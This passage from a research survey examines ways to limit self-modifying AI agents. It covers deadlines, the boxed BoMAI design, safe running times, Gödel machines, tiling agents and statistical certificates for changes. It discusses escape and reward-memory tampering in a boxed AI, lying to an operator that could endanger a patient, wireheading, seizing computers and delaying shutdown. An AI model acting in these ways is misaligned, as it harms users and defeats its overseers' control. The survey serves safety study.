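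This dilemma looks worse for long deadlines than for short ones, because an agent that has an hour to answer a question has less opportunity to produce lasting waste than one that runs an industry for decades. But the agent with an hour still has no reason to avoid lasting harm if the harmful method is slightly faster. Stopping can also do damage if the designers define it carelessly. Tyler noted that a machine whose task includes making sure it never acts after a certain date might destroy itself to be certain, possibly with a nuclear bomb.

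### An agent that is never sure it has finished

Limiting the size of a task may not get an agent to stop, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips could count a million, but it might have miscounted, or its memories of making them might be false. Suppose that the chance of an undetected error is 1% after the first count and that each recount cuts it to a tenth, so it falls to 0.1%, then 0.01%, but never reaches zero. Every recount then raises the expected score a little, and so does building more computers to do the counting. An AI that cares about nothing else therefore always has a reason to keep checking. This is known as the over-verification problem.

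A contributor to the LessWrong thread raised the same difficulty as an objection to limits on time and energy. An AI that tries to get as close as possible to a limit will spend resources on checking how close it is. It then needs a limit on the checking, and a limit on checking that limit, which leads to an "infinite tower of limits", as the contributor called it.

A deadline helps limit how long an AI keeps checking its work. If the goal is to have a million paperclips by six o'clock today, counting them at seven can't change whether the AI met it. Asking for them "as soon as possible" would not have this effect, because it governs only how fast the AI makes the paperclips, not how long it checks them afterwards. But a deadline doesn't prevent excessive checking before it arrives, so a very capable AI might still seize whatever computers it could reach by six. And if the AI can't be certain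 that six o'clock has come, it may keep counting afterwards in case its clock is fast.

Competing aims would restrain it further. An AI that has to produce ten million paperclips every year risks next year's production if its endless recounting provokes people into fighting back. That risk is probably larger than the chance that the count is still wrong after thousands of recounts. This is a reasonable argument for moderation, but it depends on people being able to resist effectively, and the yearly target brings back an objective with no final date.

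### Boxed Myopic AI

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combined a bounded objective with a physical barrier and proved something about the result. Their design, Boxed Myopic AI or BoMAI, is a reinforcement learner, a program that learns which actions bring reward. "Myopic" means that it considers only near-term reward. It runs in episodes of $m$ steps each, and at step $j$ of episode $i$ it tries to maximize the reward it expects from the rest of that episode alone:

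$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=j}^{m-1} r_{(i,k)}\right]$$

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts only by printing text on a screen, and the operator types replies and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and all its remaining steps get a reward of 0. Each episode also has a time limit. Nothing BoMAI does can affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has all the reward it will get for that episode, so it has nothing to gain from power outside the room.

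That argument assumes BoMAI understands its situation, but at first it doesn't. It must learn a world-model, a program that predicts what it will observe and what reward it will get. It starts with a very large set of candidate models and plans each episode with the most probable one. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, and this happens more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from it.

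Cohen and colleagues then noticed that by the time the door opens, the computer has stored the rewards in memory, which someone could later alter. One world-model might equate reward with what the operator gives, and another with what the memory holds. Both fit the past equally well if nobody has tampered with the memory. But under the memory model, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into starting a process that changes the stored numbers after the operator has left the room.

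BoMAI penalizes memory use so that it will favor the harmless model. Each world-model gets an initial weight proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the amount of memory it may use to make predictions during an episode and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. A model in which the outside world affects this episode's rewards must compute what happens outside before it can predict them. A harmless model can compute this after the episode ends, when memory use isn't penalized. The harmless model should therefore need less memory during the episode, and a small $\beta$ should lead BoMAI to favor it.

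The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- The true world and the mentor's true way of acting are among the possibilities that BoMAI considers from the start.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't harmless in this sense needs more memory during an episode than the true model does.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer, and no information leaves the room while the door is shut.

Given the first of these, BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, up to a gap that shrinks to nothing. The safety theorem needs the others too. Writing $\hat\nu_i$ for the model BoMAI uses in episode $i$, and "benign" for harmless in the sense above, it states that

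$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\left(\text{there is an } i_0 \text{ such that } \hat\nu_i \text{ is benign for all } i > i_0\right) = 1$$

With a severe enough memory penalty, the probability that BoMAI always plans with a harmless model from some episode onward can be made as close to 1 as desired. The proof combines three facts about late episodes: BoMAI's model becomes accurate, the penalty probably keeps the model's memory use no higher than the true model's, and an accurate but harmful model would need more memory than the true one.

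The theorem doesn't give a value for $i_0$, so it guarantees nothing about any particular episode. Cohen and colleagues argued only informally about the period before $i_0$. They expected BoMAI to learn quickly that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That seems plausible, but a theorem was supposed to replace this sort of reasoning. Their evidence for the memory assumption is also thin. They observed that, among the better-performing programs on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory.

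No one could run BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. In an online discussion of the design, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, one commenter objected that if the algorithm becomes safe only in a limit where it is far too slow to compete with other AI, its behavior in that limit is a poor guide to what a practical version would do in finite time. A defender of the design expected it to far surpass people while its models were still rough. That would make it useful early, but the safety theorem doesn't cover that stage.

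For self-modifying agents, the assumption about the computer matters most. BoMAI can print text but can't rewrite its own program, so the theorem assumes a protection that a self-modifying agent might lack. BoMAI's contribution is to make the agent's goal end at the moment when it could first affect the outside world. This solves much of the problem with clocks and successors, but it limits the AI to talking to people in a locked room.

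Even then, the operator's control of the door can give BoMAI a reason to lie. Suppose the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If they do, saying so would send the operator out of the room and cut off the reward, so BoMAI would do better to answer no. Cohen and colleagues recognized that BoMAI would aim for convincing answers rather than correct ones, but they didn't consider this kind of deception dangerous in the way that seizing power is. They thought people could find the errors and adjust the system, as they do with ordinary software, but a patient could be harmed before anyone finds the error.

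### Could anyone calculate a safe running time?

If a bounded objective is too hard to specify, people might go back to a plain cut-off, set early enough that the agent can't become dangerous first. Commenters debated this under *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), a conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, which studied AI safety, and Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University. The debate began with the worry that testing a self-improving AI could turn into deploying it, whether or not the programmers intended it.

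One participant proposed analyzing the program before running it. If the analysis showed that the program would need at least 35 minutes on a particular computer to exceed the participant's abilities, running it there for half an hour should be safe. The participant admitted that such a program would still pose some risk, because a person of ordinary abilities can do harm too. But society already has to manage that level of risk.

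Another participant doubted that anyone could produce the figure. People with the same lifespan and education achieve very different things, so half an hour might be too short for an average self-improving program but plenty for an exceptional one. Progress also comes in jumps, and no one can predict the next jump from an average trend. This participant would have cut the limit from 35 minutes to one minute, then examined the results carefully before going on. Even that would work only while people could still understand the results.

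The first participant accepted that an average was useless here, and that nobody in 2012 knew enough to set a limit. The two still disagreed about whether this ignorance had to last. The first saw the rate of self-improvement as a hard engineering problem that research might solve. The second agreed that research could help, but thought people would first have to work out what self-improvement is and how to measure it. The second participant compared this to mapping a minefield by stomping across it, because people would ordinarily learn by measuring examples, and here the first example might already be a catastrophe.

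The doubter seems to have had the stronger argument. A safe time limit has to be shorter than the time any route to dangerous ability would take, including routes nobody has thought of. Computer scientists find it notoriously hard to prove that no faster method exists, even for well-defined problems. They can easily calculate the most operations a machine could perform in a minute, but this doesn't help much unless they also know the fewest operations a dangerous improvement needs. The limit would also be valid only for the computer in the analysis, so it would fail if the agent got access to another one.

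Short runs also add up if operators save the agent's state after each one and restart from there. Thirty one-minute runs then give the agent the same half hour. The pauses help only if people use them to inspect the agent and are willing to discard it. Tyler recommended regular shutdowns for inspection, but expected people to be strongly tempted to skip them because the machines would be so useful.

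## Requiring a proof before every change

Setting a safe time limit requires some idea of how fast an agent will improve. A designer could avoid that forecast by judging each change separately. Under the strictest kind of acceptance test, the agent may rewrite any of its code at any time, but only after proving that the rewrite will leave it better off.

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) turned the idea into a detailed design. He had earlier helped develop the success-story algorithm, which lets a change take effect and undoes it if reward doesn't come in faster. The Gödel machine makes no change until it has a proof, so if its proofs are right, it shouldn't have harmful changes to undo.

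### How a Gödel machine works

The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning program. The other, the proof searcher, looks for a rewrite and a proof that it is worth making. A rewrite can replace either program or both. The hardware protects only a few items, such as the clock and the latest input.

The machine's goal is a utility function, typically the reward that it can expect over the rest of its life:

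$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the machine's state, $Env$ is the environment's state, $t$ is the current step, $T$ is the last step of the machine's life and $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$. The distribution $\mu$ describes how the environment might respond. Schmidhuber allowed for the machine extending its own life, so this goal, unlike an objective with a fixed deadline, can give it a reason to delay its shutdown.

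To prove anything about this quantity, the machine needs axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory. Reward axioms give the cost of each operation and specify which inputs count as reward, for instance that the total rises by 3 whenever two particular bits are both 1. Environment axioms restrict how the world may respond to the machine's outputs. The remaining axioms cover arithmetic and probability, the machine's own initial code, and the utility function. A program's axioms can include its own code for the same reason that a program can print itself.

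The proof searcher runs small programs called proof techniques. They can build a proof only through a few fixed instructions, which add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, delete a line or record something observed in memory. These instructions can't add an invalid step, so the machine doesn't have to check a finished proof. Another instruction stores a candidate rewrite, and another checks whether the latest line of the proof is a "target theorem":

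$$u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (b = 1),\, Env(t_1)\big] > u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (b = 0),\, Env(t_1)\big]$$

The bit $b$ controls whether the rewrite runs, and $\oplus$ means that the rest of the machine's state stays as it is. The theorem is that the machine can expect more reward if it runs the rewrite at step $t_1$ than if it carries on unchanged. If the searcher finds such a theorem before $t_1$, the machine sets $b$ to 1 and runs the rewrite.

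### Why an accepted rewrite is optimal

A machine that carries on unchanged keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. The right-hand side of the target theorem includes the reward from that later rewrite. Suppose a rewrite available now would bring 100 points over the rest of the machine's life, and never changing would bring 80. If the searcher is about to find a rewrite that would bring 120, carrying on is worth about 120. The target theorem is then false for the 100-point rewrite, and the machine should wait.

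Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows from this. If no contradiction can be derived from the axioms, then any rewrite the machine accepts has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. The rewrite is optimal by the machine's own utility function, given its axioms and its present way of searching, but another searcher might have found something better much earlier.

The left-hand side of the target theorem, the expected reward after a rewrite, also includes the effects of later changes. A rewrite might, for example, install a proof searcher that later accepts harmful changes. A valid proof therefore has to cover everything the new version will do.

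The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if the result scores higher under the current function. Suppose the current function rewards solving problems, and a proposed replacement gives a million points for doing nothing. The change would score very highly under the replacement, but it would lead to fewer solved problems, so the machine couldn't prove the target theorem. As in other acceptance tests, the old measure applies to both versions.

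Requiring a proof doesn't prevent all measure tampering. If the utility function adds up reward signals, and the axioms correctly imply that covering a camera will produce more of them, then the machine can prove that covering the camera is an improvement. Schmidhuber mentioned environments where the best policy is to trigger a pleasure center forever, as fast as possible. The machine might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. He called such environments uninteresting, but an environment where the machine can tamper with the source of its reward may be one of them.

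### Wrong axioms, missing proofs and slow searches

A proof is only as reliable as its axioms. Suppose one axiom is that the computer never loses power. The machine could then prove that it should stop saving its work to disk, because saving takes time. It would lose all its unsaved work in the first power cut. Schmidhuber acknowledged that real hardware makes errors, and suggested a version whose theorems hold only with a stated probability. That helps with errors the designers know about and can describe, but not with a false assumption they never noticed.

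Contradictory axioms are worse, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. The machine could then prove the target theorem for any rewrite. A contradiction could also arise after the machine starts running, since it adds its observations to its proofs. If an axiom rules out an event and the machine then observes it, the observation contradicts the axiom. As Schmidhuber pointed out, a prediction with a probability below 1 doesn't cause this problem, because an unlikely event doesn't contradict it.

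Some good changes have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove, however large. This didn't worry Schmidhuber, because he thought people couldn't do much with such an improvement either. That seems hasty, since people adopt many useful changes after trying them out. He could reply that the machine can use the results of such trials to prove statements about expected reward. But it would need environment axioms that are true and detailed enough, and these are hard to write for anything as complicated as the internet.

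Even when a proof exists, finding it may take too long. The initial searcher divides its time among proof techniques, giving longer ones smaller shares. With 10 possible instructions, a technique of 20 instructions gets a share of $10^{-20}$. If that technique needs 1,000 steps to produce its proof, the search takes around $10^{23}$ steps, or about three million years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber proved that the search takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest technique, but here that constant is about $10^{20}$.

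He hoped the machine would find some easy improvements early and use them to search faster. It doesn't have to calculate either side of the target theorem, only show which is larger. For instance, doubling the speed of part of the searcher might be easy to justify. But nobody has built a full Gödel machine, and later self-modifying agents have mostly replaced the proof with tests.

A false axiom is much worse for safety than a missing proof or a slow search. A machine that can't find a proof keeps its existing code, which is disappointing but adds no new danger. But if one of its axioms is false, the machine may adopt a harmful change that a valid proof from that axiom supports.

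### Trusting a successor that also uses proofs

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) asked whether an agent that requires proofs could approve a successor much like itself. They called such agents "tiling" because the design repeats from one version to the next, like tiles on a floor. Eliezer Yudkowsky was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute.

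When he announced the paper, Yudkowsky explained why he preferred proofs to statistical tests for the most dangerous changes. If each change carries an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster, an agent has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 changes. Proofs from true axioms don't add a new risk each time. There may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the axioms are wrong, but that risk doesn't grow with every proof.

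The difficulty arises when the successor will itself act on proofs. Suppose the agent reasons in a formal system $T$, a set of axioms and rules of inference, and the successor will use $T$ as well. The successor takes an action $a$ only if it has a proof in $T$ that $a$ is safe. Write $\Box_T\,\varphi$ for "there is a proof of $\varphi$ in $T$". By reading the successor's code, the agent can establish that

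$$\text{the successor takes } a \;\to\; \Box_T\,\text{Safe}(a).$$

To conclude that the successor's actions really are safe, the agent needs one more principle, for every action $a$:

$$\Box_T\,\text{Safe}(a) \;\to\; \text{Safe}(a).$$

This only says that if $T$ proves an action safe, then it is safe. Anyone who relies on $T$ presumably believes that. But $T$ can't prove it in general, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. With $\vdash$ for "proves", the theorem is

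$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box_T\,\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

In words, $T$ can prove that a proof of $\varphi$ would make $\varphi$ true only if $T$ can already prove $\varphi$ itself.

Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, and the theorem follows quickly from this. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box_T\,\varphi \to \varphi$. If we add the axiom "not $\varphi$" to $T$, the extended system proves that $T$ has no proof of $\varphi$. This is equivalent to proving that adding "not $\varphi$" to $T$ causes no contradiction, so the extended system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. Since adding "not $\varphi$" to $T$ causes a contradiction, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

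The problem for the agent takes three lines:

1. To trust the successor, the agent needs $T \vdash (\Box_T\,\text{Safe}(a) \to \text{Safe}(a))$ for every action $a$.
2. By Löb's theorem, $T \vdash \text{Safe}(a)$ for every action $a$.
3. $T$ therefore proves that every action is safe, including cutting off a hospital's power.

So if $T$ is strong enough to justify the successor, every change passes the test, which makes it worthless. If $T$ is a sensible system, the agent can't approve the successor by this argument, even though both use the same standard of proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle.

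The agent could avoid the obstacle by checking each of the successor's actions in advance. That works for a successor with few possible responses, such as a thermostat. But an agent usually builds a successor to think of things the agent hasn't, so it has to trust the successor without knowing what it will do. Tiling researchers call this requirement the Vingean principle.

### The obstacle in the Gödel machine

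Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied the obstacle in a design that separates proposing a change from approving it. A "suggester" proposes an action, along with a proof that the action is at least as good as a default, such as doing nothing. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the default action if the proof fails. The agent doesn't have to trust the suggester, however complicated it is. But when the action is to build another agent of the same design, the proof needs the principle that Löb's theorem rules out.

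They argued that a Gödel machine has the same trouble. It can't justify rewriting itself into another Gödel machine with the same axioms, because it can't prove those axioms consistent. It also has trouble comparing a rewrite with carrying on unchanged. If its axioms were inconsistent, its proof searcher might accept any rewrite, including, by luck, the best one possible. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that the proposed rewrite would do better than carrying on.

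This argument doesn't seem to cover every case. In Schmidhuber's example, a machine is in a long, unrewarding set-up phase, but pressing a lever would always bring the maximum reward. Even if the unchanged machine found the perfect policy one step later, it would have lost one step's reward, so a short proof can show that it should start pressing now. The new version only presses the lever, so the machine doesn't have to trust any further proofs. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem remains true despite the obstacle, but the machine may rarely be able to accept changes that produce a better prover, which matter most for continuing self-improvement.

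### Weaker systems and a limited number of changes

In the simplest escape, each successor uses a weaker system than the agent that built it. Start with $T_0$, the standard axioms of set theory. Then build each further system by adding the principle that whatever the previous one proves is true:

$$T_{n+1} = T_n + \{\Box_{T_n}\varphi \to \varphi \;\text{ for every statement } \varphi\}$$

An agent that uses $T_{n+1}$ can approve a successor that uses $T_n$. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because $T_{n+1}$ can prove that whatever $T_n$ proves is true, but can't prove the same about itself.

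Suppose the designers start with $T_3$:

- The original agent uses $T_3$, which includes the principle that $T_2$'s theorems are true. It can approve a successor that uses $T_2$.
- That successor can approve one that uses $T_1$.
- The next can approve one that uses $T_0$.
- The last version can't approve another successor that acts on proofs in $T_0$, because $T_0$ doesn't include the principle that its own theorems are true.

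The agent can make three such changes and then has to stop. An agent that starts with $T_n$ can make at most $n$ changes, and fewer if a change skips a level. Fallenstein and Soares gave the example of $T_7$, which allows seven changes, and didn't find this solution satisfactory.

This works like a time-out that counts changes instead of steps, though nobody intended it as a check on self-modification. Its advantage over the time-outs in the last section is that the agent has no counter in memory to reset. To regain its levels, the last version would have to build a successor that uses $T_3$ and prove that $T_3$'s theorems are true. It can't do this, because it uses $T_0$, which can't prove even that its own theorems are true. The limit therefore holds as long as the agent requires proofs and its verifier works correctly.

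But capping the number of changes is a poor way to limit how far the agent changes, because three changes could be three small corrections or three completely new architectures. An agent with few changes left would have a reason to combine many improvements into one, which would make each change harder for people to review. The designers could also start with $T_{1{,}000{,}000}$, and then the cap would hardly matter.

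Requiring a proof might also stop the agent from doing ordinary work. Fallenstein and Soares treated leaving the code alone as building an identical successor. If the agent has to justify this too, it uses up a level at every step, even when it changes nothing.

### The procrastination paradox

It is risky to instead give the agent the missing principle and hope that it does no harm in practice. Fallenstein and Soares explained why with the procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky had described in 2013. In the paradox, an agent wants a button pressed at some point and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code.

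The agent considers waiting. At the next step, it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed even if it waits again. If it trusts its own proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed in both cases, and it waits. The same argument works at every later step, so it never presses the button.

At each step the agent relies on a later step to press the button, so it never has to press it. The argument mentions proofs, but it requires only that the agent trust its future reasoning enough. An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't prove that it should trust itself, so it can't complete the argument and presses the button. In this case the Löbian obstacle protects the agent, and any way around it has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

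A deadline would solve this version. If the goal is to press by step 10, an agent that reaches step 10 can't rely on a later step and must act. Making a later press worth slightly less would also work, since waiting would then be worse than pressing now. But an agent might have many open-ended goals, and its designers would have to notice which of them it could postpone forever.

Fallenstein and Soares described a more promising escape that allows an unlimited number of changes. Fallenstein had constructed an infinite sequence of systems, all of which prove only true statements, in which each system trusts the next:

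$$T_n \vdash (\Box_{T_{n+1}}\varphi \to \varphi)$$

The numbers now go up from agent to successor, so they never run out. But the trust now covers only statements that some computer-checkable condition holds at every time. "The AI doesn't destroy the world up to time $\ell$, for every $\ell$" can have this form, but "The button gets pressed eventually" doesn't, because no finite wait could show it to be false.

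Comparisons of expected utility can also have the right form if the agent gives less weight to later rewards, to keep their total finite, and a computer can calculate the terms. Fallenstein and Soares outlined, without full details, how an agent could use this to justify successors indefinitely, but they still considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

### Whether the obstacle matters for real systems

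Real agents are unlikely to run everything on formal proofs, so this work may not matter much. A commenter on the 2013 announcement thought it probably didn't, because one could equally well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it evaluates positions. With so many possible models, the commenter saw little chance that work on this one would turn out to be relevant.

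Yudkowsky replied that research has to start somewhere, and that a precise model is useful even when wrong, because people can say exactly what it fails to do. He argued by analogy that people who can't say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power don't understand the game well enough to build a player with limited power. Fallenstein and Soares added that logic is a poor tool for describing the physical world but a natural one for reasoning about source code.

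The commenter's doubt seems reasonable for systems that change through retraining, since nobody knows how to write useful axioms about how a large network will behave with new weights. Proofs are more plausible for small pieces of ordinary code, such as a protected core. But the paradox could affect any agent that trusts its future self, even one that never proves anything.

### Agents that reason with probabilities

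An agent could settle for being confident that its successor's reasoning is sound, instead of proving it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. But Fallenstein and Soares noted that a probabilistic system designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle had almost the same procrastination paradox.

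Probabilities also make it harder to divide the agent into a suggester and a verifier. A suggester could make a bad change look good by showing the verifier only the favorable evidence, because new evidence can lower a probability. It couldn't mislead the verifier this way with a proof, which remains valid whatever else the agent learns. Yudkowsky gave this difference as the reason the division wouldn't work for agents that maximize expected utility.

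An agent with limited computing power also needs probabilities for mathematical statements that it hasn't had time to settle. It might give a 10% chance that a certain distant digit of pi is 7 until it calculates the digit. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a method for this called logical induction. By the traditional test, an agent's probabilities are reasonable if no bookmaker can offer a set of bets that the agent would accept and be certain to lose on. A bookmaker who knew all of mathematics could always beat an agent that didn't, so logical induction requires only that no such set of bets be easy to find. Demski and colleagues explain that this gives the agent some useful ways to reason about its own beliefs.

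They also identify two gaps. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done little computation. Also, at any moment, it has assigned probabilities to only finitely many statements. A full description of its own beliefs is much longer than any of those statements, so it can't treat its future beliefs as ordinary possibilities to plan for.

Demski and colleagues proved tiling results for an idealized agent that avoids these difficulties. The agent uses updateless decision theory, so it takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before seeing its present evidence. In one version, the agent chooses a complete policy for all situations at once. If its utility depends only on its outward behavior, then for any policy that includes self-modification, there is another with equal utility that produces the same behavior without it. The agent therefore never strictly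 prefers to modify itself.

The proof is short because the agent makes all its decisions in advance, leaving later versions nothing to work out. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying, so they considered an agent that chooses each action separately. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses a button twice without remembering its other choice, and gets \$10 for green both times, \$5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks the chance that its other choice is green is below one third, red looks better. It could then choose red both times and get only \$5, which would give it a reason to change how it makes decisions.

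They proved that this version also never strictly prefers to modify itself, but only by assuming that such failures don't occur. They assumed that each self-modification can change the response to only one situation and can't cause further self-modifications. They also assumed that the agent, before it knows what its best future action is, rates that action at least as highly as it would if it knew. They compared this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

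These results also leave out the main reason for self-improvement. The idealized agent always finds the action it rates best, so it has nothing to gain from thinking faster. The theorems give conditions under which this agent would have no reason to change how it decides. A limited agent can't use them to decide which improvements to accept.

A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken the assumption about knowing the value of future choices. It first allows the agent's estimate to be wrong by some amount $\varepsilon$, and shows that self-modification can then look better than the alternatives by at most $\varepsilon$. It then considers an agent that learns from experience over many rounds, with an error of $\varepsilon_t$ in round $t$, and argues that the average error disappears:

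$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \to 0$$

A guarantee about the average error rate is weak protection against dangerous changes. Suppose the agent makes a serious error in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. It makes 1,000 such errors in the first million rounds, so the average is small and keeps shrinking. But the errors never stop, and a lower average later doesn't help if one of them has already led to an irreversible change.

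The result also needs further conditions. In one version, the agent's choices in different situations have to be independent in a certain sense. According to the manuscript, this condition can be dropped if the agent keeps trying every combination of actions, though less and less often. The agent can do this without modifying itself, by taking the outward actions that a modified version would take. But trying them all is dangerous if some of those actions are irreversible. The proofs are new and need independent checking.

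In the LessWrong thread *seeking collaborators*, one participant reported losing interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem because the probabilistic results seemed strong enough and their solutions less suspicious. But none of these results yet shows that an agent with limited computing power could approve a long series of better-reasoning successors while keeping the total risk of disaster small. The manuscript assumes that the agent's beliefs and its successor's come from the same logical inductor, and leaves open what happens when the successor has its own. *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring program MATS, describes Demski's project there on a similar question. The project represents human scientific and philosophical progress with one inductor and AI progress with another, to study when one should trust the other.

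## Requiring a statistical test before every change

An agent that can't prove a change will help can still test it, which takes no axioms. It could run the old and new versions on the same tasks and adopt the new one only if it does clearly better. But tests are sometimes wrong, and a self-modifying agent may run a great many of them.

### Repeated tests and the error budget

Suppose an agent tests each change at the 5% level, so that a useless change has a 5% chance of passing. If it tests 100 useless changes and the results are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is

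$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

or 99.4%. Yudkowsky's argument for proofs relied on the same arithmetic.

The risk per change doesn't have to stay fixed, though. Suppose the designers will tolerate a total chance $\alpha$ of ever adopting a useless change. They can allow the $k$-th test a chance of $\alpha/(k(k+1))$. This equals $\alpha/k - \alpha/(k+1)$, so nearly everything cancels in the sum:

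$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\alpha}{k(k+1)} = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{1}{n+1}\right) < \alpha$$

With $\alpha$ at 5%, this schedule, called an error budget, allows a 2.5% chance of a mistake on the first test, 0.83% on the second, 0.045% on the tenth and about 0.0005% on the hundredth. The chance of at least one mistake can't exceed the sum of these chances, which stays below 5% however many changes the agent tests. This holds even if the results aren't independent.

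Repetition is also a problem within a single test. An ordinary test assumes that the sample size is fixed in advance. If the agent instead checks the results after every task and stops as soon as the new version looks good enough, each check gives a useless change another chance to pass. An anytime-valid test lets the agent check any number of times without this problem.

One such test tracks an imaginary gambler who starts with \$1 and bets on the new version in each comparison. The gambler's money grows by 20% if only the new version solves the task, shrinks by 20% if only the old version does, and otherwise stays the same. If the change is useless, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching \$40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The first test in the budget can therefore accept the change when the gambler reaches \$40.

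Later tests need more evidence, but not much more. If the new version wins 60% of the comparisons that have a winner, the gambler typically needs about 180 such comparisons to reach the \$40 required by the first test. The tenth test requires \$2,200, which takes about 380 comparisons, and the hundredth requires \$202,000, which takes about 610. Small improvements are harder to detect. With a win rate of 55%, a gambler who stakes this much typically makes no progress, so the agent would usually miss a real improvement. With a smaller stake, the agent would eventually detect it, but more slowly.

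### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses these tools to build a self-modification procedure that replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical certificate. The agent proposes changes and may first screen them with quick checks. It then freezes the chosen candidate, the current version and the scoring rule. Before seeing any results, it sets aside the test's share of the error budget, which is used up whether or not the candidate passes. It then compares the two versions on fresh data and installs the candidate only if it passes the test.

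Let $r(s, Z)$ be the score of version $s$ on a task $Z$ drawn from a distribution $P$, and let $U(s)$ be its average:

$$U(s) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim P}[r(s, Z)]$$

If each test is valid, the probability that the agent ever adopts a change that fails to raise $U$ is at most $\alpha$. So with probability at least $1-\alpha$, $U$ never falls. This guarantee is weaker than what the Gödel machine has to prove, because each test compares only the versions before and after a change and doesn't account for the later changes each might lead to. It also doesn't ensure progress, since an agent that rejected every change would satisfy it.

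In a 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues measured how many extra comparisons this protection requires. In one experiment, a program chose how finely to divide an interval when estimating integrals. A policy that adopted any change that did better on eight sample tasks adopted at least one harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The full procedure never did, and its final success rate was 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the simpler policy, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons. Testing each change at a fixed 5% level, with no overall budget, also avoided every error and needed slightly fewer comparisons than the full procedure, so the experiment supports careful testing but not the budget in particular.

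The two methods did give different results in a simulation with made-up effects. With flat 5% tests, between 3.4% and 4.0% of runs included a mistake, compared with 0.2% or less under the budget. Both figures are far below the 99.4% in the opening example, partly because an initial screen removed most of the useless changes. Nearly all the mistakes the budget prevented were changes with no effect, so it prevented little harm. It also made the agent miss useful changes. When the available improvements were small, the agent adopted an average of 0.32 useful changes per run with the budget and 1.30 without it.

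The procedure was also tested on an image classifier. The program trained three copies at different learning rates and selected the best for confirmation. In 25,000 random draws from a set of held-out images, only the selected copy was right 3,941 times and only the original was right 954 times, so the program adopted the copy. It then trained three more copies from the new version. The best of these scored 0.4 points higher during development, but it won 401 comparisons and lost 405 on confirmation, so the program rejected it. This shows the whole cycle working on a real learning system, but only for two tests, and choosing among preset learning rates is a much more limited change than an agent rewriting itself.

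The revision also describes the team's earlier results on learning systems as exploratory. In some of those results, the average gain was positive but the reported lower bound on the gain was below zero, so the bound couldn't justify adopting the change. If the researchers who designed the certificate had trouble applying it, an agent's developers could too.

The budget may eventually end self-modification. Wu and colleagues proved that if each test can gather only a limited amount of evidence, in a certain technical sense, the agent will almost surely adopt only finitely many changes. Fallenstein and Soares's weakening proof systems also allowed only finitely many changes, but there the designers could choose the number. For tests of 512 win-or-lose observations, Wu and colleagues' upper bound on the expected number of changes is $2^{512}\alpha$, which is far too large to predict when the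 changes will stop.

### Certificates for a coding agent

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, put a similar test inside a coding agent called SEA. Its language model stays frozen, but the agent can change parts of its harness, including the limit on its own steps, and the mixture of strategy hints it gives the model. Each round produces a certificate that records the decision and how much of the error budget it used, so that people can audit the run afterwards.

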